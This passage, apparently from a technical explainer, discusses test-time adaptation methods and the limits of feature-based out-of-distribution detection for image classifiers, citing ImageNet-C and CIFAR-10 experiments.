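Tent and SoTTA improved accuracy on the known classes but made the new classes harder to recognise. UniEnt improved both, although its filter rejected only 77% of the house numbers. On ImageNet-C, with corrupted images of similar-looking new classes, its AUROC was only 50.1%. An engineer should therefore not let a network learn from flagged inputs on the assumption that they are corrupted images of known classes.

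Comparing scores from different encoders might help identify the cause of a high score. Among the encoders Bhuyan tested, a high score from only the ResNet-50 would weakly suggest corruption.

A flag also does not show that the prediction is wrong, which is why BROAD evaluates error detection separately.

The absence of a flag doesn't guarantee that an input comes from the training distribution either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. They conclude that feature-based methods test whether features are far from those seen in training, not whether the input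 comes from another distribution. This is a strong objection to using the check as a general OOD detector, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants to know when features become unusual.

Success on natural corruptions is also no evidence that the test is secure against an attacker who optimises inputs to get a low score. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that attacks aimed at a particular detector typically go undetected.
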